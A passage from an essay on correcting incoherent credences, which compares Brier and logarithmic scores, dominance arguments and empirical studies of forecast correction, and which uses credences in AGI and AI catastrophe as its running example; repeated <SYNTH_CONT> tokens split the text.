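| Linear | Brier | 0.460 | 0.460 |
| Linear | Generalized KL | 0.483 | 0.444 |
| Geometric | Brier | 0.458 | 0.496 |
| Geometric | Generalized KL | 0.496 | 0.496 |

Pooling credences before correcting them gives the same result as correcting them first when linear pooling is paired with squared distance, or geometric pooling with generalized KL. Pettigrew proves that each is the only additive Bregman divergence for which this holds with its pooling method.

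Pettigrew calls the results "booster rockets" because they support no conclusion alone but extend other arguments to new conclusions. They turn a reason to prefer linear pooling into a reason to prefer squared distance, and vice versa. Pettigrew's reason to prefer linear pooling is that if we combine coherent people's credences in any other way, there is an alternative that every one of them expects to be more accurate. This is true for every additive strictly proper score, so the argument is neutral between scores by itself, but combined with the results it supports the Brier score.

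But when everyone learns the same fact, geometric pooling gives the same result whether they update before or after pooling, and linear pooling usually doesn't. This gives advocates of geometric pooling an argument for generalized KL, though it also depends on the premise that order shouldn't matter. Pettigrew defends this premise by saying that if the two orders give different results and we have no principled reason to prefer one order, we can't justify acting on either result. He rejects the suggestion that incoherent credences are worthless until corrected, and so should be corrected first, because correcting after pooling would restore coherence just as well.

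### Scores and decisions

Credences also guide action, and this gives another way to choose a score. Mark Schervish showed in 1989 that proper scores correspond to different mixtures of decisions, and Levinstein later developed the idea philosophically. Suppose a precaution costs q and prevents a loss of 1 if D happens. A person who minimizes expected cost takes the precaution when their credence x in D is above q. Compared with someone who knows the future, they waste q if they take it and D is false, and lose an extra 1 − q if they skip it and D is true. Now average over many such precautions, giving weight m(q) to those with cost q:

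penalty if D is true = ∫ₓ¹ (1 − q) m(q) dq

penalty if D is false = ∫₀ˣ q m(q) dq.

A constant weight of 2 gives the Brier score, (1 − x)² and x². A weight of 1/(q(1 − q)) gives the logarithmic score, −ln x and −ln(1 − x), and a weight of 1/q gives the score behind generalized KL. In each case the weight m equals φ″, the second derivative of the score's convex function φ. Because φ″ also determines how far each credence moves in a correction, a credence moves least where the most decisions depend on it.

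The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states that every continuous spread of decisions yields a continuous strictly proper score, and that every such score comes from some spread. The Brier score suits a person whose decisions are spread evenly over all thresholds. The logarithmic score puts extra weight on thresholds near 0% and 100%. Cheap precautions against an enormous loss have low thresholds, so the logarithmic score may suit a government deciding on safeguards against AI catastrophe better than the Brier score does. The government probably has few decisions that depend on whether catastrophe is 99% or 99.9% likely. If so, a score that weights each threshold q by 1/q would fit better than either standard score.

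Gabrielle Kerbel, building on work by Sophie Horowitz, replaces decisions with guesses. A person must guess either that a proposition is true or that an event with a known chance will happen, and scores 1 for a correct guess. For a person with credence x in the proposition, the expected score, averaged evenly over all the known chances, is 1 − (1 − x)²/2 if the proposition is true and 1/2 − x²/2 if it is false. Apart from the scale and starting points, this is the Brier score. The result depends on the even average, so a person who cared more about small chances would get a different scoring rule.

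The practical approach gives each person a reason to prefer a particular score, but people face different decisions, and the same person may need one score for D and another for T. It also offers little to someone who wants accurate beliefs for their own sake.

If a forecaster's pay depends on the score, their attitude to risk also matters. *Some Comparisons among Quadratic, Spherical, and Logarithmic Scoring Rules* finds that, in many situations, the logarithmic rule is the least affected when a person doesn't value each additional dollar equally. But the distortion is relatively small, so this isn't a strong reason to choose that rule.

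Douven and Marjieh (2026) used a large set of people's probability judgments to test which score best predicts whether people make correct yes-or-no judgments. A proposition counted as believed once a person's credence in it passed a threshold. The spherical score predicted best for lower thresholds and the Power 3 rule for higher ones, while the Brier and logarithmic scores were rarely the best. Much of the scores' success came from rewarding calibration and sharpness (roughly, the willingness to give credences far from the middle), but the Brier and spherical scores also had predictive power beyond that.

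The dependence on the threshold is expected from Schervish's result, since a single threshold covers a very narrow range of decisions. The study is good evidence against choosing Brier or logarithmic scoring merely because they are familiar. But it measured how well scores predict correct judgments, not whether moving to a score's nearest coherent forecast improves judgments.

### Whether proper scores assume what they should prove

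Norton, in *Circularity in the Scoring Rule Vindication of Probabilities*, objects to the whole class of strictly proper scores. He argues that accuracy alone implies very little, and that philosophers derive the laws of probability from it by choosing scores that already favour them. If the exponent in the Brier score changes from 2 to 1.99 or 2.01, the credences that dominate are no longer probabilities. For three outcomes treated alike, they add up to about 0.995 or 1.005 respectively. With an exponent of 4 and 28 outcomes treated alike, each outcome gets a credence of 1/4, so the credences add up to 7.

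Joyce's best answer appeals to known chances. If someone knows only that a die is fair, the rational credence in each face is 1/6, and a good scoring rule shouldn't give any other forecast a better score on every outcome. He argues that any coherent credences could match the known chances in some situation, so a scoring rule shouldn't let other credences dominate them. Hájek doubts that premise because it isn't clear that propositions about mathematics or about chance itself have chances. Norton objects that requiring a scoring rule to allow all coherent credences already excludes all incoherent ones.

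Norton also finds that strictly proper scores reward incoherent people for misreporting their credences. If Amira uses her credences of 0.5 and 0.1 as weights on the two possible outcomes, her expected penalty under a partition-based strictly proper score is lowest when she divides both by their total and states 0.83 and 0.17. These values are the same for the Brier and logarithmic scores, but stating them doesn't always make her more accurate. If the pandemic doesn't occur in 2019, her Brier penalty rises from 1.06 to 1.39. Norton's result depends on how she calculates the expectation. If she treats each credence as the probability of one proposition and 1 minus that credence as the probability of its negation, she does best to state her actual credences, 0.5 and 0.1.

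Norton is right that strict propriety is a substantial assumption. But the Brier and logarithmic scores both satisfy it, so his criticism gives no reason to prefer one to the other.

### Which score suits the AI forecaster

For a coherent distribution over three or more outcomes, the arguments favour the logarithmic score. It depends only on the probability assigned to the outcome that occurs, gives the same total whether a forecast is scored in stages or all at once, and fits Jeffrey's rule for updating credences. The Brier score has none of these properties. The strongest objection is Dunn's, that some wrong answers are closer to the truth than others, a difference the logarithmic score does not take into account.

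Little of this helps the forecaster with 0.20 for D and 0.10 for T, who has no such distribution. The logarithmic score loses those advantages when D and T are graded separately, and the uniqueness proofs for the Brier score rest on premises that a supporter of logarithmic scoring can reasonably reject, so the arguments exclude neither score here. The remaining choice is how to treat small probabilities, which hardly affects this forecaster but matters a great deal to the one with 0.10 for D and 0.001 for T.

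Suppose that second forecaster can buy a precaution that costs 2% of the loss it would prevent. They would buy it after the Brier correction, which puts p(doom) at about 5%, but not after the logarithmic correction, which puts it at about 1%. Caring about decisions with low thresholds is a reason to use the logarithmic score, yet here it leads the forecaster to decline the precaution because it treats the 0.001 credence in AGI as precise. The logarithmic correction makes sense if the forecaster had good grounds for that number, but the Brier correction is less harmful if 0.001 was just a way of saying "very unlikely".

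## Whether a forecaster ought to adopt the nearest correction

Suppose the forecaster has chosen the Brier score, equal weights, and a list containing only D (catastrophe) and T (AGI). The nearest coherent correction replaces the stated credences of 0.20 and 0.10 with 0.15 each. Whether the forecaster should now believe 0.15 is a further matter, because three claims are easy to run together here:

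- The stated forecast is defective.
- Some other forecast is sure to score better.
- The forecaster should adopt the projection.

The dominance theorem shows that some other forecast is sure to score better, and Joyce infers from this that the stated forecast is defective. Someone could accept both the theorem and Joyce's inference and still have no reason to forecast 0.15.

### Changing as little as possible

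Pettigrew supports moving to the nearest coherent forecast by appealing to minimal mutilation, the principle that someone replacing credences they know are flawed should pick the unflawed set that requires the least change. Philosophers also use this principle to defend rules for updating on new evidence, such as Jeffrey conditionalization. *Aggregating abstaining experts* (2017) applies the principle to groups, using a method that Daniel Osherson and Moshe Vardi introduced in 2006. The combined forecast is the coherent one with the smallest total distance from the experts' forecasts.

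The principle of minimal change is more convincing for updating than for correcting incoherence. The old credences may have been fine before the new evidence arrived, and they reflect what the person had learned so far, so it makes sense to keep as much of them as possible. When the credences in D and T clash, at least one is mistaken, and staying close to a mistake has no obvious value. Minimal change is sensible if both are slightly off, but much less so if one is right and the other is badly wrong.

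Pettigrew adds that the guaranteed gain in accuracy would explain why people should correct incoherence this way. But many other forecasts also guarantee a gain, and the projection differs only in guaranteeing the largest one. That difference matters most to a forecaster who has no other basis for choosing among them.

A group's combined forecast can also depend on which opinions its members state when every member is coherent. In *Aggregating abstaining experts*, Amira gives credences of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1 to three possibilities, exactly one of which is true. Benito gives 0.2 and 0.6 to the first two and doesn't mention the third, although his other credences imply 0.2 for it. If he states that 0.2, the combined forecast under squared distance is 0.25, 0.60 and 0.15. If he doesn't, it is 0.2625, 0.6125 and 0.125. The post treats this as a shortcoming of the method, since Benito holds the same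 opinions either way.

### Moving part of the way

Few people will ever be coherent about everything, so it matters whether partial corrections help. *Graded Incoherence for Accuracy-Firsters* proves that if the score is convex, moving any part of the way along the straight line from the stated credences to the projection lowers the penalty. This is because the penalty at a point on the line is at most a weighted average of the penalties at the two ends, and the penalty is lower at the projection than at the stated credences.

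Under the Brier score, the penalty falls all the way from the stated credences to the nearest coherent correction, but this isn't true of every convex score. The logarithmic correction is 1/7 for both D and T. If AGI causes a catastrophe, the logarithmic penalty falls from 3.912 at the stated credences to 3.871 at 1/6 for D and 1/8 for T. It then rises to 3.892 at the correction. Stopping at 1/6 and 1/8 would have been better in that case, but worse if AGI never arrived.

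Julia Staffel uses results like these to explain why being less incoherent is good even for people who will never be fully coherent. Moving towards coherence makes a person's credences more accurate and reduces the amount a bookmaker could be sure to win from them. Konek keeps the accuracy half of this explanation but replaces the sure loss with his measure of how well credences guide decisions, which is a second strictly proper score. He then looks for a small step that is sure to improve both scores.

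Suppose we lower D from 0.20 by a small amount a and raise T from 0.10 by a small amount b. If AGI is harmless, both changes reduce the penalty. If AGI doesn't arrive, lowering D reduces the penalty and raising T increases it. If AGI causes a catastrophe, lowering D increases the penalty and raising T reduces it. As a credence x rises, its penalty increases at the rate xφ″(x) if the proposition is false and decreases at the rate (1 − x)φ″(x) if it is true. The two changes together therefore reduce the total penalty in all three cases when b/a lies between (8/9)r and 2r, where r = φ″(0.20)/φ″(0.10).

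| Score | Rise in T for each unit that D falls |
| --- | --- |
| Logarithmic | 0.50 to 1.13 |
| Brier | 0.89 to 2.00 |
| Spherical | 1.18 to 2.65 |

The Brier range overlaps both others, but the logarithmic and spherical ranges don't overlap each other. So if a forecaster measures accuracy by the spherical score but makes decisions that suit the logarithmic score, no small change to their credences is sure to improve both their accuracy and their decisions. Konek finds the same conflict for credences of 0.9 in a claim and 0.2 in its negation, Phil's credences in the earlier example.

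Konek's amended argument therefore assumes that a person's two scores, one for accuracy and one for decisions, are "sufficiently similar". He proves that this is enough for credences in a claim and its negation, but he doesn't defend the assumption at length. The assumption lets him drop Staffel's requirement that the accuracy score be convex, so his version covers someone who measures accuracy by the spherical score and decisions by the Brier score.

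Babic questions whether being closer to coherence is a lasting advantage. In his example, two people have incoherent opinions about a coin's chance θ of landing tails. One spreads credence over the possible values of θ in proportion to 1/(1 − θ), which has an infinite total. The other uses 1/√(θ(1 − θ)), which has a total of π. Coherence requires a total of 1, so the second person starts out closer to coherence.

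They toss the coin once and update by multiplying each credence by the probability of the result. If the coin lands tails, the first person's total is still infinite. If it lands heads, the first person's total becomes 1, which is perfectly coherent. The second person's total is π/2 either way. A coin toss can therefore make the more coherent person the less coherent one, even though both update in the same way.

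The result depends on not rescaling the credences after the toss. Babic doesn't rescale them because that would erase the incoherence he wants to study. De Bona and Staffel (2021), in *Updating Incoherent Credences*, instead look for updates that end in coherent credences without adding to the original incoherence. In their example, Jane and Clara both give 0.4 to A and B together, 0.4 to B without A, and 0.9 to B, which is incoherent because the first two should add up to the third. If they learn that B is true, Jane plans to give A a credence of 0.5 and Clara plans to give it 0.3. Both would end up coherent, but only Jane's plan preserves the even split in their original credences.

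Babic's example counts against stopping partway to coherence, but not against completing the projection, because a forecaster who becomes fully coherent and then updates in the standard way stays coherent whatever the evidence.

### Why dominance never blames a single credence

On reflection, the forecaster might decide that the timeline was right and only p(doom) was wrong, and so keep T at 0.10 and lower D to 0.10 or less. This is an ordinary conclusion and may well be correct, but a dominance argument can never support it.

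Under a strictly proper score, moving a credence away from the proposition's truth value (1 if true, 0 if false) increases its penalty. If the forecaster lowers only D, the penalty on T stays the same in every case, so the total penalty is higher if AGI causes a catastrophe. The same argument applies to changing any single credence under any additive strictly proper score, as long as the proposition could turn out either true or false.

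For D and T we can say more:

- Raising both gives a worse score if AGI doesn't arrive.
- Lowering both gives a worse score if AGI causes a catastrophe.
- Raising D and lowering T gives a worse score if AGI is harmless.

Every forecast that dominates the stated one therefore lowers D and raises T. A forecaster who moves only to a dominating forecast has to treat both numbers as partly wrong, even if only one of them was wrong.

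Dominance also restricts what the forecaster can think about how dangerous AGI is. Giving 0.15 to both D and T implies that AGI, if it arrives by 2040, is certain to cause a catastrophe. Some dominating forecasts are less extreme, but under both the Brier and logarithmic scores, every coherent one puts the chance of catastrophe given AGI above 50%. That chance would be exactly 50% at 0.10 for D and 0.20 for T, where the lens of dominating forecasts ends.

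Suppose the forecaster has good reason to put the chance of catastrophe given AGI at 30%. Keeping T at 0.10 would then mean lowering D to 0.03, and keeping D at 0.20 would mean raising T to about 0.67. Both forecasts are coherent, but no coherent forecast that fits the 30% figure dominates the original.

The forecaster could add the 30% for catastrophe given AGI as a third stated credence. The logarithmic correction would then be 14.7% for AGI, 8.1% for catastrophe and 55% for catastrophe given AGI. This nearly doubles the well-supported 30%, because the calculation adjusts all three credences without regard to how well supported each one is.

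### When the evidence settles one of the credences

Kenny Easwaran and Branden Fitelson developed this kind of conflict into an objection to Joyce. In *Round Table on Coherence (Part II)*, Fitelson considers a person with a credence of 1/3 in each of a proposition P and its negation, whose evidence requires a credence of exactly 0.3 in P. Under the Brier score, the coherent forecasts that dominate hers give P between about 0.473 and 0.527. According to the accuracy argument, her credences are defective because these forecasts dominate them, but she would be wrong to adopt any of the forecasts because her evidence rules them all out.

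The objection borrows from Joyce's own argument against absolute error, which is that absolute error conflicts with the evidence about a fair die. Easwaran and Fitelson agree about the die, but they think Joyce then needs to show that a proper score can't conflict with the evidence in a similar way.

Evidence can conflict with a correction even when it only limits a credence to a range. Pettigrew (2012), in *Roundtable on Coherence*, describes a person who gives 0.1 to each of three propositions and whose evidence limits the first to at most 0.1. If exactly one of the three must be true, every forecast that dominates this one under the Brier score gives the first proposition more than 0.1. The person has to either stay dominated or ignore the evidence.

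The AI forecaster is in the same position if the evidence supports a credence in AGI of at most 0.10, because every dominating forecast raises the credence in T. To see how much following dominance would increase the expected penalty, suppose the evidence supports exactly 0.10 for T and 0.05 for D. The table gives the expected Brier penalties under those probabilities.

| Credences in D and T | Expected Brier penalty |
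| --- | --- |
| 0.20 and 0.10 (stated) | 0.1600 |
| 0.15 and 0.15 (projection) | 0.1500 |
| 0.10 and 0.10 | 0.1400 |
| 0.05 and 0.10 | 0.1375 |

The projection improves on the stated credences, but lowering D to match T does better. This doesn't depend on the 0.05, because if the evidence supports 0.10 for T, coherence means that it supports at most 0.10 for D, and 0.10 is then a better credence in D than anything higher. Lowering D to 0.10 therefore has a lower expected penalty than the projection under every additive strictly proper score.

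### Replies to the objection

Some replies deny that evidence can settle a single credence. Pettigrew says David Lewis and Williamson hold that all evidence consists of propositions a person learns for certain. If so, evidence never directly requires a credence of 0.3. Pettigrew asks whether this view of evidence is realistic. Another reply, which he tentatively attributes to Joyce, is that evidence constrains credences only as a whole, so that evidence requiring 0.3 for P also requires 0.7 for its negation. Pettigrew responds with a comparison to full belief. His point is presumably that evidence can support each of several beliefs that can't all be true, as when someone believes of each ticket in a lottery that it will lose.

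Evidence plausibly constrains the credences in D and T together. Evidence that AGI has at most a 10% chance of arriving by 2040 is also evidence that a catastrophe caused by AGI has at most a 10% chance. If evidence does constrain credences together, it never favours incoherent ones, and the person in Fitelson's example should move to 0.3 and 0.7. But this doesn't justify adopting the projection, because the evidence still rules out 0.15 for T.

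Pettigrew also offers a reply that accepts the objection but limits its effect. He applies the dominance argument only to initial credences, those a person has before getting any evidence. The person then has no evidence that could rule out the dominating forecasts. To justify their current credences, people must propose plausible initial credences, cite the evidence they have received since, and update on it by conditionalization. Someone who starts out coherent and updates this way remains coherent, so nobody can justify incoherent credences.

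This would explain what is wrong with 0.20 and 0.10, but it gives the projection no role. The forecaster would have to say what they would have believed about AI before seeing any evidence, and then update on that evidence. Few people could do this with much confidence, and the result could be any coherent pair of credences.

Joyce and Pettigrew both reject Dominators, so neither recommends a forecast just because it dominates another. Konek quotes Joyce's discussion of Joshua, who gives 0.2 to both sides of a coin with a known 20% chance of heads. Joyce compares the case to saying that Churchill, in northern Manitoba, has better weather than the Antarctic station Vostok in every season. Someone can say this without recommending Churchill's climate. Joyce thinks Joshua should reconsider his evidence, which supports 0.2 for heads and 0.8 for tails, rather than adopt any of the credences that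 dominate his own.

Konek compares moving halfway to the projection, which is 0.5 for each side, with moving halfway to the known chances.

| Joshua's credences in heads and tails | Brier penalty if heads | Brier penalty if tails | Expected, given the known chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.20 and 0.20 (stated) | 0.680 | 0.680 | 0.680 |
| 0.35 and 0.35 (towards the projection) | 0.545 | 0.545 | 0.545 |
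| 0.20 and 0.50 (towards the chances) | 0.890 | 0.290 | 0.410 |

Moving towards the projection is sure to improve Joshua's score. Moving towards the chances makes his score worse if the coin lands heads but gives him a better expected score, and Konek shows that this is true under every strictly proper score. Joshua knows the chances, so he has little reason to prefer the guaranteed improvement. Nobody knows the chance of AGI by 2040 as Joshua knows his coin's, but a forecaster with good evidence about one of the two questions can make the same kind of argument with less confidence.

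Meacham, in *Can All-Accuracy Accounts Justify Evidential Norms?*, argues that being dominated counts against a forecast only if nothing else counts against the forecast that dominates it. He discusses someone who has credence 3/5 in both a proposition and its negation, and knows only that the chance of the proposition is 3/5. Under the Brier score, the coherent forecasts that dominate hers give the proposition about 1/2, which conflicts with the known chance. So dominance alone doesn't show that her credences are impermissible.

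A different argument can show that credences should match the known chances. For any credences that don't match them, there are matching credences with higher expected accuracy under every possible chance function. Credences that match the chances are coherent, so nothing dominates them. The person's incoherence is still a fault, but on this argument the natural repair is 3/5 and 2/5, rather than something close to 1/2 for each.

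Meacham adds that the argument from chances can fail too if we also accept that people should divide their credence evenly when they have no evidence. We would need to know everything that bears on what a person should believe before we could say which forecasts are acceptable.

Meacham notes that, as Easwaran and Fitelson showed, applying dominance and evidence one after the other can give different results depending on the order. Suppose the evidence rules out any credence in AGI above 0.10. If we apply the evidence first, no remaining forecast dominates 0.20 for D and 0.10 for T, so the stated credences survive, and so would even 0.99 for D and 0.10 for T. If we apply dominance first, it eliminates every incoherent forecast, and the evidence then leaves only coherent forecasts with T at 0.10 or below. The second result is clearly more sensible, but that doesn't explain why dominance should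 come first.

Pettigrew has tried to avoid the conflict by deriving the rules about evidence from accuracy too. He keeps the Brier score as the only measure of value and changes the decision rule to take into account what the chances or the evidence would lead one to expect. Meacham replies that a decision rule can bring in considerations unrelated to accuracy. For example, one could combine the Brier score with a rule that favours higher credences in the existence of God and "derive" that everyone should be certain that God exists.

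Meacham's reply seems right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* also finds that the value of matching the evidence is harder to explain in terms of accuracy than the value of coherence is. If evidence matters in its own right, the forecaster needs more than a comparison of scores to decide whether to adopt the projection.

### How the forecaster arrived at the numbers

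The projection does not depend on how much thought the forecaster gave each number. Unequal weights can reflect differences in thought, but any positive weight on D still moves T above 0.10, even if the forecaster studied timelines for months and guessed p(doom) with little thought.

Pettigrew suggests that people may be incoherent because the calculations are too hard, because coherence is not worth the effort, or because they considered each proposition separately without noticing how the propositions are related. He raises these causes when discussing whether to correct experts' credences before or after combining them, and suggests that the cause could help decide between methods that are otherwise equally good.

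He considers one argument of this kind, that credences formed separately should stay separate for as long as possible, which would mean combining the experts first. He finds it weak because treating the propositions separately is what caused the problem. But his general suggestion applies even more directly to a single forecaster, who can often find out what went wrong:

- If the forecaster thought the question about T was asking about 2030, then only T needs to change, and the new credence could be far above 0.20.
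- If the forecaster included catastrophes that don't involve AGI in D, then the two original opinions may not conflict at all, and D needs a new estimate under the stricter definition.
- If the forecaster estimated both numbers roughly from the same vague sense of how fast AI is advancing, then meeting in the middle is reasonable.
- If the forecaster never compared the two questions, they should do so now, and the answer doesn't have to be anywhere near 0.15.

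The projection is most useful when the forecaster has nothing like this to go on, and Staffel recommends moving towards it only then. Konek notes that Staffel doesn't intend her theory as general advice on becoming more coherent. It is a way of judging credences, and what a person should do about them also depends on their evidence and on whether the effort is worthwhile. Similarly, De Bona and Staffel want to identify what makes an update good, whatever process a person uses to reach it.

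The nearest correction has a limited but practical use. An analyst working with old forecasts usually can't ask the forecasters what they meant or which answers they had thought about most, so correcting the numbers may be the best option. The forecaster who said 0.20 and 0.10, however, can still think about both questions again.

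## Whether coherent correction makes real forecasts more accurate

The dominance theorem guarantees that the nearest coherent correction improves a forecast's score, but not that the improvement is large enough to matter. For the forecaster who gives 0.20 to D (catastrophe) and 0.10 to T (AGI), the Brier correction guarantees an improvement of only 0.0025 per credence. Real forecasters may be much more incoherent, and a correction can improve the score by more than the guaranteed amount. Researchers have measured the improvement in practice by correcting people's forecasts on questions that later resolved and comparing the scores before and after.

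### Correcting human judges

In *Aggregating disparate estimates of chance*, Osherson and Vardi (2006) used real data to test their method of combining a panel's forecasts, which relies on squared distance. One data set came from 47 MBA students at Rice University, who forecast events involving stocks in the third quarter of 2000.

Predd, Kulkarni and colleagues, in *Scalable Algorithms for Aggregating Disparate Forecasts of Probability*, analyzed the same data with a faster method and added four panels. Students forecast economic indicators, two groups of basketball fans forecast Houston Rockets games, and Houston homeowners answered questions about local house prices and pollution. Each person gave probabilities for 34 events, of which ten were simple and 24 joined two simple events with "and" or "or".

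People often give "A and B" a higher probability than B alone, a mistake psychologists call the conjunction fallacy. The clash between D and T has the same form, since D is the claim that AGI arrives and causes a catastrophe.

The table gives the average Brier penalty per forecast. In the last column, the correction applies to all the panel's forecasts together.

| Panel | People | Stated | Each person corrected | Plain average of panel | Panel corrected together |
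| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stocks | 47 | 0.309 | 0.273 | 0.286 | 0.245 |
| Economic indicators | 31 | 0.243 | 0.220 | 0.207 | 0.200 |
| Basketball, first game | 29 | 0.239 | 0.205 | 0.203 | 0.188 |
| Basketball, second game | 36 | 0.228 | 0.207 | 0.196 | 0.191 |
| House prices and pollution | 17 | 0.318 | 0.257 | 0.234 | 0.220 |

Correcting each person's forecasts separately cut the average penalty by 9% to 19%. The reduction of 0.021 to 0.061 per forecast is roughly 8 to 24 times the reduction guaranteed for the AI forecaster. This is a substantial improvement for a calculation that uses no information about stocks or basketball. But answering 0.5 to every question gives a penalty of 0.25, and the stock and housing panels still had higher average penalties than that after correction.

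The theorem already implied that the Brier penalties would fall, so Predd and colleagues also used a measure that it doesn't cover. They took the average credence in events that happened and subtracted the average credence in events that didn't. Individual correction widened this gap in all five panels, from 0.064 to 0.109 for stocks and from 0.129 to 0.210 for housing. A uniform pull towards the middle would have narrowed the gap, so the Brier results can't be explained merely by correction moderating overconfident answers in that way. Some of the gain probably still comes from logic alone, because correction tends to lower credences in "A and B" that are too high, and A and B happen together less often than either happens separately.

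An analyst with forecasts from a whole panel gets much of the benefit of correction just by averaging them. In four of the five panels, the plain average was more accurate than each person's forecasts corrected separately. Correcting the panel's forecasts together was the most accurate method in all five, with penalties 3% to 14% lower than those of the plain average.

Finding the nearest coherent set takes too long for large panels, so Predd and colleagues correct one small group of related events at a time, such as A, B and "A and B", and cycle through the groups repeatedly. Each step is a projection, so no step raises the Brier penalty. Correcting the 1,598 stock forecasts took about ten seconds, compared with several hours for Osherson and Vardi's method. The result may not be fully coherent, and even if it is, it may not be the nearest coherent set. The approximation made almost no difference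 for individual students in the stock panel, whose average penalty was 0.273 with the quick method and 0.272 with the exact one.

### Giving coherent people more weight

Incoherence may also help identify which forecasters to trust. In *Aggregating Probabilistic Forecasts from Incoherent and Abstaining Experts*, Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2008) let panel members choose which events to assess. According to a later review, giving coherent members more weight made the study's sports and economic forecasts more accurate.

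In *Aggregating Large Sets of Probabilistic Forecasts by Weighted Coherent Adjustment*, Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2011) used a much larger set of forecasts, with nearly half a million probability estimates from about 16,000 people on the 2008 US presidential election. Correction that weighted people by their estimated credibility produced significantly more accurate combined forecasts than correction with equal weights.

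Karvetski and colleagues (2013), in *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts*, tested the idea on general knowledge. They asked 58 psychology students for the probabilities of four related statements on each of 60 topics. On one topic, the statements were that Neil Armstrong was the first man on the moon, that he wasn't, that Buzz Aldrin was, and that one of the two was. Thirty students saw a statement on every other topic before the next one on the same topic. The other 28 saw the related statements together.

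Collins, Mandel and colleagues reanalysed these answers in *The Wisdom of the Coherent*. They first corrected every student's probabilities by squared distance, then drew simulated groups of up to 100 students and compared coherence-weighted averages with equally weighted ones. Weighting students by their coherence on the topic reduced the average absolute error by up to 21.4%. Both kinds of average used corrected probabilities, so this gain comes from the weights and not from the correction.

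The size of the gain may be partly due to the use of absolute error, which rewards exaggeration. Collins and colleagues note that the heaviest weights often went to answers that were both coherent and certain. These answers were usually right but incurred a large penalty when wrong.

Weighting worked best when the related statements were far apart. Collins and colleagues suggest that students who know about Armstrong give matching answers without trying, whereas students who are guessing can match their answers only by remembering what they said dozens of questions earlier. When the statements appear together, anyone who notices the connection can make the numbers add up. A student's coherence on other topics predicted accuracy much less well, so the method seems to detect knowledge of a particular subject more than general skill with probability.

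If AI forecasters are similar, inconsistency between credences stated in separate conversations is a sign that the forecaster has no settled view on at least one of the questions. That is a reason to give both credences less weight in a group average. Moving both to 0.15 hides the inconsistency but doesn't add the missing knowledge.

Collins and colleagues also reanalysed 2,858 people's answers to a puzzle about two species of turtle. The information in the puzzle determined the correct answers, so people who reasoned coherently from it were also correct. Weighting by coherence improved accuracy here too, but the heaviest weights sometimes did worse than moderate ones.

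### Squared distance against KL

These corrections use squared distance, so their success doesn't show that squared distance is better than the alternatives. Predd and colleagues mention that their method extends to other Bregman divergences, including relative entropy (KL divergence), but they test only squared distance.

Suppose each stated credence is a coherent credence plus random noise, and the noise is typically the same size whether the credence is 0.5 or 0.01. The nearest coherent forecast by squared distance is then the most likely set of original credences. If the noise were instead the same size in log-odds, the most likely shared credence for D and T would be the logarithmic correction, 1/7. Which correction is more accurate depends partly on whether people's errors shrink as their credences approach 0 or 1, which researchers could measure.

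Real judges also give probabilities of 0 and 1, which the logarithmic correction can't change. In an illustration from Predd and colleagues, a judge gives 0.95 to A, 0 to B and 0.60 to "A and B". The Brier correction moves the last two to 0.30 each, while the logarithmic correction lowers "A and B" to 0. If one panel member gives an event 0 and another gives it 1, every coherent forecast is infinitely far from at least one of them under the logarithmic score. An analyst using that score would first have to replace such answers with something like 0.01 and 0.99, and the correction would depend on the replacements.

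Hess and Levine ran a small comparison on words with a missing letter. One method predicts the letter from the two letters before it and another from the two after it, each using frequencies from a list of 10,000 common English words. For "EM*IL", the first method gives E a probability of 0.39 and the second gives it 0.02. Binary KL divergence, which belongs to the logarithmic score, combines these into 0.14. Its reverse gives the plain average, about 0.20. Squared distance would also give the average here, so the experiment in effect compares the logarithmic and Brier corrections.

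Over all the five-letter words on the list, binary KL and generalized KL each gave the highest probability to the actual letter about 34% of the time, and reverse binary KL did so about 33% of the time. The difference is slight, and the test checks only which letter gets the highest probability, not whether the probabilities are accurate.

The task also suits the logarithmic score because small probabilities, such as the 0.02 for E, come from counting words, whereas a forecaster's 0.001 for AGI by 2040 may not be based on counts of anything.

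### Language models

Language models are convenient subjects because a researcher can ask one model thousands of linked questions in separate sessions, so that it has no access to its earlier answers. Recent studies have found a lot of incoherence this way, but most don't test whether correcting it would make the answers more accurate.

In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) asked 15 models for probabilities about the next day's return on a stock. They divided the possible returns into four ranges and asked about all 14 events that can be built from them. In one case, a model gave two neighbouring ranges probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.3833 but their combination 0.8167, which is 0.0334 more than the sum.

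They measured incoherence by the guaranteed betting profit per unit staked, which is 0.05 for D and T. The average was about 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B and 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. The models' Brier scores differed much less, ranging from 0.197 to 0.216.

More coherent models were generally more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91. The correlation doesn't show that making a model's answers coherent would make them more accurate, since a more capable model may be better at both.

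The profit measure limits how much the Brier correction is guaranteed to improve the score. A profit of 0.01 means that the credences can be made coherent without changing any of them by more than 0.01, so the guaranteed reduction in Brier score is at most 0.01², or 0.0001, per credence. For a model as coherent as GPT-OSS-120B, the guaranteed reduction is usually almost zero. For a model that needs changes of 0.20, it could be as much as 0.04, about twice the difference between the best and worst Brier scores in the study.

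The wording of a request also affects coherence. GPT-OSS-120B became less coherent when the person mentioned drinking coffee that morning, and much less coherent when the person offered a gut feeling of 70%. Averaging five answers to each question helped only modestly, because the model gave the same answer all five times in 95% of cases. Asking about all 14 events in one request removed nearly all the incoherence. This method requires no choice of distance, but the resulting answers may not be more accurate, since students in the Armstrong experiment who saw related statements together could also make their answers fit without knowing more.

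*JevBench* (Feng, 2026) shows that a program can be highly coherent without being accurate. The benchmark checks whether models that return probabilities over a fixed set of answers obey 50 laws of probability and choice. Scores for 21 models ranged from 56.5 to 83.9. A reference program that ignores the question and gives every answer the same probability scored 89.4, although its accuracy was no better than chance. A developer who trained a model only to be coherent might get something like this program. Projection is less prone to this problem because it keeps the corrected credences as close as possible to the stated ones.

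*Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) tested two models on 160 items, each with three possible labels, by asking whether a given label applied and whether it didn't. The two probabilities should add up to 1. For Jev, a commercial model built to answer with probabilities, the sum was off by 0.064 on average. For Qwen3.8-27B, a general language model, it was off by 0.122 when the model wrote its probabilities out and by 0.293 when the researchers read them from its next-word predictions. The Brier correction is guaranteed to lower the total Brier score by 0.043 for a pair whose sum is off by 0.293, compared with 0.002 for a pair whose sum is off by 0.064.

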